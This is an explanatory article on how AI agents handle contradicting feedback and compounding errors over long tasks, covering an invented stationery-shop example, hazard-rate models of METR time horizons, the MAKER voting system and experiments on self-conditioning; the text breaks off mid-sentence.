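# Do AI agents keep their decisions when the world pushes back? Error compounding, recovery and commitment over long tasks

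## How an AI agent acts, receives feedback and revises a plan

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) carries out a task by acting and reading the results. People use agents to write and test software, answer customers, search for information and operate desktop programs. Unlike a chatbot, which is finished once it has answered the question, an agent may take hundreds of actions before it stops, and most of them depend on something it did or concluded earlier.

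Long tasks rarely go as planned. A program fails its tests, or a customer turns down an offer that the agent expected them to accept. *Contradicting feedback* is any result from the environment, or any objection from a person, that conflicts with an assumption in the agent's plan. The agent then has to work out what happened and whether the plan still makes sense. Responding well takes *judgement*, which means reading the situation correctly and choosing a fitting response, and *commitment*, which means keeping to that response while the reasons for it hold and dropping it when they no longer do.

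### One pass through the loop

In an invented example, an agent runs a small stationery shop. The owner has told it to keep notebooks in stock and spend at most £800 a week. Its *tools*, which are functions the model can call, let it count the stock, place orders with suppliers, buy advertisements, and read and send email.

On Monday morning the software around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together a text containing the owner's instructions, a description of the tools and any messages so far. The model reads this text and produces a request to count the stock. The harness runs the count, adds the result (50 notebooks) to the end of the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This completes one pass through a loop in which the model reads, decides, acts and receives a result. On the second pass the model requests the sales log, which shows about ten notebooks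 sold a day. On the third it orders 200 notebooks from the regular supplier at £2 each, and the supplier's website confirms the order for delivery on Thursday.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. Developers often add other ways to stop. *Building effective agents*, an early guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, mentions pauses at which a person can step in and a limit on the number of passes. The guide uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for those in which programmers have fixed the sequence in advance.

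Some of what the model writes has no outside effect. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a language model should mix written thoughts with its actions, and many later agents follow its pattern of thought, action and observation. It added the space of language $L$ to the set of available actions $A$, so that the agent chooses from $A \cup L$. A thought such as "stock runs out on Friday, so the delivery must come before then" does not change the stock, but it joins the text that the model reads on every later pass, so it can change what the agent does next.

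### How a decision becomes a premise

On Tuesday a school asks for 60 notebooks, to arrive the following Monday. The shop has 40 left, but the model's input lists 200 more due on Thursday, so the agent accepts. On Wednesday it schedules a weekend discount and spends £30 on advertisements. Both decisions are sensible if the notebooks arrive, but the agent makes them without checking that assumption. The supplier's confirmation appears beside the stock count in the input, so the agent can easily treat a promised delivery as stock the shop already has.

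The mathematics of the loop shows why early decisions have such reach. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting under incomplete information. At step $t$ the environment has a true state $s_t$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ that reveals part of it. Leaving out any rewards that the environment returns, the agent has a history

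$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $a$ is one of its own past actions. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action in light of that history. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

Monday's order therefore affects Wednesday's discount in two ways. It changed the state, since the shop has £400 less and a supplier owes it notebooks, and it remains in the history on which the agent bases every later choice. The last formula contains a probability because the same action in the same situation can have different results. For example, the supplier may deliver on time for nine weeks and late in the tenth.

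On Thursday evening of the tenth week, the stock tool shows 10 notebooks in stock and no deliveries. This contradicts the assumption behind the order, the promise to the school and the weekend discount. If the agent follows up with the supplier but leaves the discount running, it has revised only part of its plan. To revise the rest, it must review its earlier decisions and find the others that relied on the assumption.

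It can do so only because it reads results as they come in, which Li, Jin and colleagues call closed-loop. An open-loop agent chooses its whole sequence of actions from the first observation, so the shop would advertise its discount on Saturday regardless of what was in stock. A closed-loop agent is able to correct its plan, but it can still read Thursday's result and carry on as before.

### The record and the world

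The *record* is everything about the task that the agent has in front of it, including its own past actions and their reported results. The *world* is the actual state that its actions have produced, such as files, database rows, orders and money. On Thursday evening, the two differ until the stock count comes back, because the record shows 200 notebooks due that day when there are actually ten on a shelf. The agent has to choose its actions using only the record, even though the school cares only about the state of the world.

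*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, makes a similar distinction between the transcript of an attempt and its outcome. The transcript, or *trajectory*, is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the results it received. The outcome is the final state of the environment. In the guide's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

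The record can also be shorter than the trajectory. Every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can handle at once, and a long task can fill it. Bolin explains that when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a smaller set of items that represents it. This is usually harmless. But suppose the supplier's confirmation described Thursday as an estimate, and the shop agent's summary reads "200 notebooks ordered, arriving Thursday". The agent then works from a firmer promise than the one it received, and it couldn't discover the difference by rereading the summary, though it could by counting the notebooks on the shelf. Anthropic advises that agents obtain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, through tool results or by running the code they have written.

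### Simulated, isolated and live settings

Agents work in environments that vary in how real they are. In a *simulated* shop, the supplier and customers exist only as program code or as replies generated by another language model, and the late delivery is scripted. In an *isolated* shop, the agent uses working software, including a real stock database and order form, on a computer with no connection to a real supplier. In a *live* shop, the supplier is a real company and the £400 has left the owner's account.

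*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) divides this range more finely, into five levels of realism. The lowest level is saved logs, with no agent acting. Above it are simulated tools whose replies a language model generates, then sandboxes, then containers that run real tools in isolation, and finally live systems. The sandbox level includes both made-up and real tools, so it covers both simulated and isolated environments.

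Tests on saved logs measure only a single decision. A tester can show the agent the shop's record up to Thursday evening, ask for the next action, and compare the answer with what an expert did. The tester doesn't learn what the agent would have done on Friday, after seeing the consequences of its own choice.

Developers usually simulate an agent's environment so that they can repeat a test under the same conditions. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, describes a test that uses a virtual website because real websites keep changing, which makes results hard to reproduce. A simulation can repeat a supplier's late delivery a hundred times and change only the wording of the supplier's apology, which a live shop cannot do. However, Anthropic points out that automated tests can give false confidence when they do not match the way people use the agent. Monitoring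 a live system avoids that problem, but customers then encounter failures before the developers do, and there is often no agreed right answer for grading the agent's actions.

### Four ways to fail after contradicting feedback

Late on Thursday the supplier emails to say that its printing press has broken down and it cannot give a new delivery date. A second supplier sells similar notebooks for £3 each and delivers on Saturday if it receives the order by noon on Friday. A good response would be to buy 100 from the second supplier for £300, enough for the school and a few days of ordinary sales, and to cancel the discount. This would bring the week's spending to £730, which is within the owner's limit.

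The agent's judgement can fail because it misreads the situation or because it chooses a poor response. In the first case, it might look up the original order, see the status "confirmed", take this to mean that the goods have arrived, and enter 200 notebooks as stock. Its next actions might be reasonable for a shop with 200 notebooks. In the second case, it might understand the email but order 200 notebooks at £3, which takes the week's spending to £1,030.

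An *execution error* is a mistake in carrying out a step that the agent correctly chose. For example, the agent decides to order 100 notebooks but enters 10 in the quantity field. Li, Fung and colleagues put such errors in a separate category, which covers harm that arises when an agent turns an otherwise reasonable plan into a specific tool call. Their examples include sending an email to the wrong recipient and transferring money to the wrong account.

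The remaining kind of failure is in commitment. Here the agent reads the email correctly, chooses the second supplier, and writes down that the order must go in by noon. It then spends Friday morning reloading the first supplier's tracking page until noon has passed. The agent makes no mistake in reading, choosing or typing, but it does not act on its decision.

### Holding a bad plan and dropping a good one

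In that last case the agent kept a plan that it had already found reason to give up. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and give up a plan it should keep. Suppose the email had said instead that the notebooks were printed and packed, but the lorry had broken down and a replacement would bring them on Saturday morning. Waiting would then be a sound plan, because the school doesn't need the notebooks until Monday. The table compares the agent's two options under each email.

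| | Agent keeps the plan to wait | Agent drops the plan to wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan sound** (replacement lorry due on Saturday) | Good plan kept. The school gets its notebooks on Monday. | Good plan dropped. The agent cancels the order and pays £3 elsewhere for notebooks that were already on their way at £2. |
| **Plan unsound** (press broken, no delivery date) | Bad plan held. Friday noon passes and the school gets nothing. | Bad plan dropped. The second supplier delivers on Saturday and the school gets its notebooks. |

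Whether a decision counts as sound here depends on what the agent could have known when making it. If the replacement lorry also broke down, waiting for it would still have been the right decision.

A wrong cell in the table can reflect poor judgement rather than failed commitment. An agent that waits for the broken press because it misread the email has misjudged the situation, and it may be acting consistently on that mistaken conclusion. To attribute the error to commitment, an observer needs separate evidence that the agent had assessed the situation correctly, such as a thought it wrote on Thursday night. A written thought is evidence of the agent's assessment but not proof, because it may not be what produced the next action.

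The table also shows why changing a plan is not an error in itself. An agent that never changes its plan will be right whenever the lorry is late and wrong whenever the press is broken. An agent that drops its plan at the first bad news will be wrong whenever the lorry is late, but a test that used only broken presses would give it a perfect score. Anthropic warns more generally that tests should include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, or developers will end up training for one side only.

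An agent often keeps its goal but changes how it pursues it. Yao and colleagues give the example of a cook who finds there is no salt and uses soy sauce and pepper instead. The cook has abandoned a step but is still making dinner. Similarly, the shop agent that switches suppliers is still trying to fill the school's order. Most real plans also have several parts, so the agent can keep its order with the first supplier and postpone the discount, a choice that fits neither of the two columns.

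### What a final score leaves out

Most tests of agents report whether the task succeeded. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls task completion a predominant measure of performance, but notes the complaint that it gives little detailed insight into failures. In the shop, a checking program might look in the database on Monday for a delivery of 60 notebooks to the school. It would give a zero to an agent that misread the order status, one that typed 10 instead of 60, and one that reloaded the tracking page until it was too late, although each failure would need a different remedy.

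An agent can also pass a test by luck after making a poor decision. The agent that waited for the broken press passes if the supplier finds a forgotten box of notebooks on Saturday. Bad luck can make an agent fail even when it did everything right, for example if the second supplier's van has an accident. Repeating the test many times evens out the luck, but the average still does not show what caused the failures.

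Sometimes the score is wrong because the agent found a solution the test did not allow for. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The company advises testers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, since agents often find valid solutions that the designers did not foresee. It also advises them to read the trajectories, because only these show whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a good solution.

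In the shop example, some cases are easy to diagnose from the trajectory. It shows the 10 in the quantity field, or a note about Friday noon followed by a morning of tracking checks. It is harder to diagnose an agent that read the supplier's email, wrote nothing, and kept checking the tracking page. The agent may have misread the email, or it may have understood it and failed to act, and the trajectory would look the same in both cases.

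## How small errors add up over a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99 times out of 100 will still fail most tasks of 100 steps. The simplest model of this supposes that a task has $t$ steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, that success on one step has no bearing on the next, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then

$$S(t) = p^t.$$

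With $p = 0.99$, the agent succeeds on 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. Solving for $t$ gives the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to some level $s$:

$$t_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent's chance of completing a task falls to 80% after 22 steps and to 50% after 69. At 99.9% accuracy, it falls to those levels after 223 and 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate.

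Now let the agent repair a share $r$ of its errors before they do lasting damage. Only the unrepaired errors count, so

$$S(t) = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^t.$$

If the agent repairs half of its errors, its success rate on the hundred-step task rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate rises to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. The formula assumes that a repair takes no extra steps, although a real one does. The value of $r$ can only be found by experiment.

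Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularized the argument in talks in 2023. He counted each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes as a step, and concluded that long answers would almost surely go wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions often don't hold for agents. Steps differ in difficulty, and many mistakes do no harm. An agent that reads results as they come in can also notice and undo mistakes.

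Errors are also not independent. The shop agent that counts a promised delivery as stock will make several bad decisions from one false belief, and models tend to make more errors when their record already contains some (self-conditioning). If the error rate per step stays fixed, linked errors make a long task more likely to succeed. Take a task with two steps, each of which fails in 10% of runs. If the failures are independent, 81% of runs succeed. If the same runs fail at both steps, 90% succeed, because the second error occurs only in runs that have already failed. Linked errors make long tasks harder when they raise the error rate of later steps or make repair less likely.

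### Ord's half-life

Step counts are an awkward measure of task length because two agents may divide the same task differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from the research organisation METR, instead uses the time a person takes to do the task. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The *time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

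The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's first results followed the simple compounding model. He assumed a constant *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. With $\lambda$ for the hazard rate and $t$ for human time,

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This is $p^t$ again, with $t$ counting minutes instead of steps. The 50% horizon then works like a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

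The model predicts that the horizon at success rate $p$ is $\ln p / \ln q$ times the horizon at success rate $q$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The 80% horizon should therefore be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, the horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

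He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". But he had compared the curves by eye, and he asked for a proper statistical test. He also noticed that the people in METR's data did not follow his model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. A constant hazard rate would give 0.4% at twelve hours, since that is eight half-lives. (Ord's essay has 6.25%, which is the value for six hours, so the gap is wider than he claimed.)

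### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) ran the test on METR's data with a model that lets the hazard rate change. He used the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study how machine parts fail:

$$S(t) = \exp\!\big(-(\lambda t)^\kappa\big), \qquad h(t) = \kappa\lambda(\lambda t)^{\kappa-1}.$$

Here $h(t)$ is the hazard rate after time $t$. If $\kappa = 1$, it is constant, and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rate rises if $\kappa$ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if $\kappa$ is below 1. With $\kappa = 0.6$, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time $t$ doubles.

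Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model he tested. The strongest models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human value was about 0.37. The next table shows what these values imply for an agent whose 50% horizon is known.

| $\kappa$ | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on tasks four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
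| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.32 | 1/69 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 1/110 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | about 1/1,200 | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.05 | about 1/93,000 | 31% |

Of two agents with the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower $\kappa$ is more likely to finish very long tasks but also more likely to fail very short ones.

In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He was persuaded because the Weibull shape parameter $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every model, with values he read as clustering around 0.6, at the low end of Hamilton's range. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

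The two also agree on what has improved. As models became stronger, $\lambda$ fell, but $\kappa$ showed no clear trend. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the horizon at every success rate, which fits METR's early finding that the 50% and 80% horizons were growing at nearly the same pace. Hamilton warns that he estimated two related numbers from limited data, especially for weak models that failed almost immediately.

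His results are stronger evidence against a constant hazard rate than for the Weibull curve. METR fits a logistic curve, which also has two adjustable parameters. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven, with the logistic fitting slightly better overall. The two curves are nearly the same at middling success rates but differ at very high and very low ones. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does.

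More data of the same kind would not settle this. METR (2026) estimates in a January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in the task or its scoring in fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Recovery or a mixture of tasks

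Hamilton uses METR's records of whether each run succeeded to compare success on tasks of different lengths. The "hazard rate in the second hour", for example, comes from comparing two-hour tasks with one-hour tasks. Hamilton reads the falling hazard rate partly as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, but his curves do not follow any agent through a task.

The same pattern can appear without recovery. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent gets through each hour of them with 90% probability, while the other half are hard, and it gets through each hour with 30% probability. The hazard rate is constant within each group. Across both groups, one-hour tasks succeed 60% of the time, two-hour tasks 45%, three-hour tasks 38% and four-hour tasks 33%. From these totals, the chance of failing in the next hour appears to fall from 40% to 25%, then to 16% and 12%. This happens because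 few of the longer hard tasks succeed, so the successes at those lengths come mostly from easy tasks.

Ord had pointed out this possibility in his first essay, and there is evidence that tasks of similar length do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest measurements, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third and always failed another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

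*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a similar result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but had a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts at the same task. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been 2%.

Differences between tasks can therefore explain at least part of the fall in the hazard rate, though recovery may also contribute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This claim compares newer models with older ones, and it can be true even if $\kappa$ does not change. A model that repairs twice as many errors at every stage of a task has a lower $\lambda$ but the same $\kappa$. To find out whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, researchers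 would have to record when each run went wrong, or introduce a known error into a run and see what follows.

The same doubt applies to the gap between agents and people. METR's human results pool people of different ability, which produces a low $\kappa$ even if each person has a constant hazard rate. METR also says that its human testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. People may well be better than agents at repairing their mistakes, but the difference between a $\kappa$ of 0.37 for people and 0.6 for agents is not enough to show it.

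### The 80% horizons of 2026

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes. The 80% length is about a fourteenth of the 50% length. It would be a third under Ord's constant hazard rate and about a seventh under a Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.6$. Taken at face value, the measurement corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.43, which is closer to the value for humans than to the value for earlier models.

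The ratio of this model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon may be unreliable, partly because of a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. METR (2026) corrected the mistake in March, which lowered those horizons by up to 20%. If the correction lowered this model's 50% horizon by the full 20% and left its 80% horizon unchanged, the ratio would be about one eleventh.

The two horizons are also not independent, because METR reads both from one logistic curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model does better on very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at anything. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, fitted a different statistical model to the same data and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice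 as long as METR's. Doubling the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 would bring its ratio to a seventh, which is the value $\kappa = 0.6$ predicts. This agreement is suggestive at best, because Barry made his comparison around the release of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The 50% horizons are uncertain too. METR's (2026) January table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the set that should take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The February figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is just below that limit.

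The direction holds up. The 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon for the best model of early 2025, and a smaller fraction for a leading model a year later. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five should treat Claude Opus 4.6 as good for software tasks of an hour or two, even though its 50% horizon is longer. Other kinds of work can be much harder for agents. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

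### Ten models at four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou measured the effect of task length directly. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four bands by how long a person would need to do them. They ran ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) three times on each task under two harnesses, which gave 23,392 completed runs. One was the plain loop of thought, action and result, and the other added a notepad for the agent to write in. The table gives average results for the plain loop. The last three rows show a score that gives partial credit for finished subtasks.

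| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents clearly did worse on longer tasks, but how much worse depended on the kind of work. Software scores fell by half, while document scores hardly changed. The number of actions probably explains much of this difference. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. If errors compound with each action, the time a person needs will be a poor guide to an agent's errors wherever the agent can do an hour of reading in one call.

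Khanal and colleagues claim, based on two models, that success falls faster than compounding predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They assume that tasks in the third band are four times as long, which gives a predicted success rate of $0.758^4 = 33\%$, but they observe 22%. For Mistral Nemo, they assume that task length doubles from the first band to the second, and again find a lower success rate than predicted.

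The other results don't support this. Under the same fourfold assumption, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, do better than predicted in the third band. Four is also too low a factor if length means human time, because the shortest task in that band takes six times as long as the longest in the first. With a factor of six, all ten models do better than predicted. The averages also rise slightly from the third band to the fourth. This looks more like Hamilton's falling hazard rate than accelerating failure, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could again produce it.

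They explain the supposed acceleration by saying that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one. As the two-step example showed, this cannot by itself lower the success rate below $p^t$, since persisting in an error only affects runs that have already gone wrong. They also report that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs in the shortest band and 25% in the longest. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks were harder from the start.

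Their finding about "meltdowns" needs similar care. They look for moments when an agent's behaviour collapses by measuring how varied its tool calls are over a window of five. An agent crosses the threshold by using at least four different tools in those five calls, which might be flailing or might be competent work on a complicated task. An agent stuck repeating a single call would score zero and never be counted as having a meltdown. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the strongest models, crossed the threshold most often, in 19% and 13% of runs on the longest tasks.

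No model scored higher with the notepad on the two longer bands. Four models lost between 0.06 and 0.14 points of partial credit, and the other six changed by 0.03 or less. Writing notes used up actions and space in the context window, and the researchers had capped both. These caps may also have lowered scores on the longest tasks generally, since they ended some runs before the agent had finished. All ten models were open-weight, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models of 2026.

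### A million steps without an error

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing a long task into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% on the longest tasks to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. But the agent would have to succeed at every short task, and at 92.9% each, it would complete all of a set of four only 74% of the time. Dividing the task therefore helps only if something catches a failed short task before the next one begins.

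Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built MAKER, a system that does this using gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model even for 2025. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of getting every move right is effectively zero.

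Each call to the model covered one move. The input contained only the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model answered with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It then passed the winning position to the next call, so wrong answers that lost the vote did not affect later moves.

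Voting works because an error has to win repeatedly to do any harm. In the worst case, the correct answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer gets all the rest. If the winner must lead by $k$ votes, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each vote is correct with probability $p = 0.999$ and a move needs a lead of $k = 3$ votes to win, a wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, and the chance of a million correct moves is 99.9%. With $p = 0.99$ and the same lead, that chance falls to 34%, but raising $k$ to 4 brings it to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times longer needs only a little more voting per step. The full run finished without a wrong move.

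Voting takes a practical amount of computation only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two calls would almost never give the same complete sequence, so voting could rarely select an answer. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that a model with 99% accuracy would need more than 20,000 times as much computation with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

The wrong answers must also differ from one call to the next. If a wrong answer is the most likely one at some step, adding votes makes it more likely to win. In a trial on 10,000 moves, each attempted twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few positions were unusually confusing, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both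 wrong.

The Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The prompt gave the strategy, so the experiment tested only execution, not the judgement needed to find a plan. A few numbers describe the position completely, and a move always has the expected result. The researchers could also compare answers exactly and measure the model's accuracy in advance, because they knew the correct move for every position. They leave open whether important real problems can be divided this way. They report only early trials, on multiplying large numbers, in which agents also voted on how to divide the task.

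Much ordinary work is hard to divide this way. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that saw only the current state of the program would lack that knowledge. In the stationery shop, several copies of the agent could vote on which supplier to use before paying one. But if they all read a summary that presents Thursday's delivery as certain, they will probably all make the same mistake, and the vote won't catch it.

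## What an agent's past mistakes do to its next steps

Under the compounding formula $p^t$, the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, but in practice one mistake can make the next more likely. If the shop agent orders 10 notebooks when it meant to order 100, the mistake affects both the world, where stock will run short, and the record, which now contains a botched order. Even if the supplier sent 100 notebooks anyway, the botched order would still be in the record and could affect what the agent does next.

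### A running total with wrong answers planted in it

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how the record of a model's earlier turns affects its next steps, using a task that needs almost no judgement. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57. Any mistake is an execution error, because the model is told which word to look up and given its number.

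The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, usually counted to measure its size). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, that would mean about 95% accuracy per turn, which is lower than the model achieved at the start.

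Accuracy fell as the task went on, but not because mistakes carried over from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, so if the model had wrongly written 67 and the next word was worth 25, they counted 92 as correct. The separate operations were also easy for the models, which stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell when they had to keep a running total, and fell faster when they also had to look up each number.

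The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The record was getting longer, and language models often do worse with long inputs. It was also filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of earlier turns was always the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

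Both causes mattered. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect called *self-conditioning*.

Larger models mostly stayed accurate as tasks got longer, but they were still prone to self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. All three got worse as the number of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained largely to predict how a text continues, and a conversation full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input, so they have no obvious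 protection against a pattern of errors.

### Models that reason before they answer

The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. They learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

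Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not work as well: Gemma3 models given this instruction still did worse after wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues also tried telling models to check the previous total before adding to it. This helped the Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checking used so much text that they ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

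One possible reason for the thinking models' success is that their training rewards right answers more than plausible continuations. Another is that the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started each turn more or less afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. They also found that Gemma3 12B, which has no thinking mode, made fewer mistakes when they showed it only the most recent turns.

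Ignoring the past works well for a running total, where the latest total and the next word are enough to continue, but the shop agent has to remember what it ordered on Monday to know what should arrive on Thursday. The experiment therefore shows that some reasoning models can disregard old mistakes when they don't need the old answers, but not how well they work when they have to rely on a flawed record.

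Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in more realistic tasks, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. By their estimate, runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until it failed made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They warn that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion.

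Repeated mistakes are also weak evidence of self-conditioning, because an agent that misunderstood the task at the start will probably keep making the same mistake whatever its record contains. Showing that the recorded mistakes caused the later ones would require editing the record and running the agent again, as in the running-total experiment.

All the models in that experiment date from 2025 or slightly earlier, and the result for thinking models comes from a single family.

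### Repeating a call that has just failed

The models in the running-total task are never told that their earlier answers were wrong. Agents often do get this information, because the harness adds a failed call and its error message to the record before the model continues. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether seeing the failed call and its error makes the model less likely to try the same call again.

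He used six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In the main test they worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, for example for finding a contact or creating a calendar entry. Gumaan stopped each task just before a call that was bound to fail, perhaps because it left out a required detail. He then compared how likely the model was to write that exact call before and after the failure entered the record:

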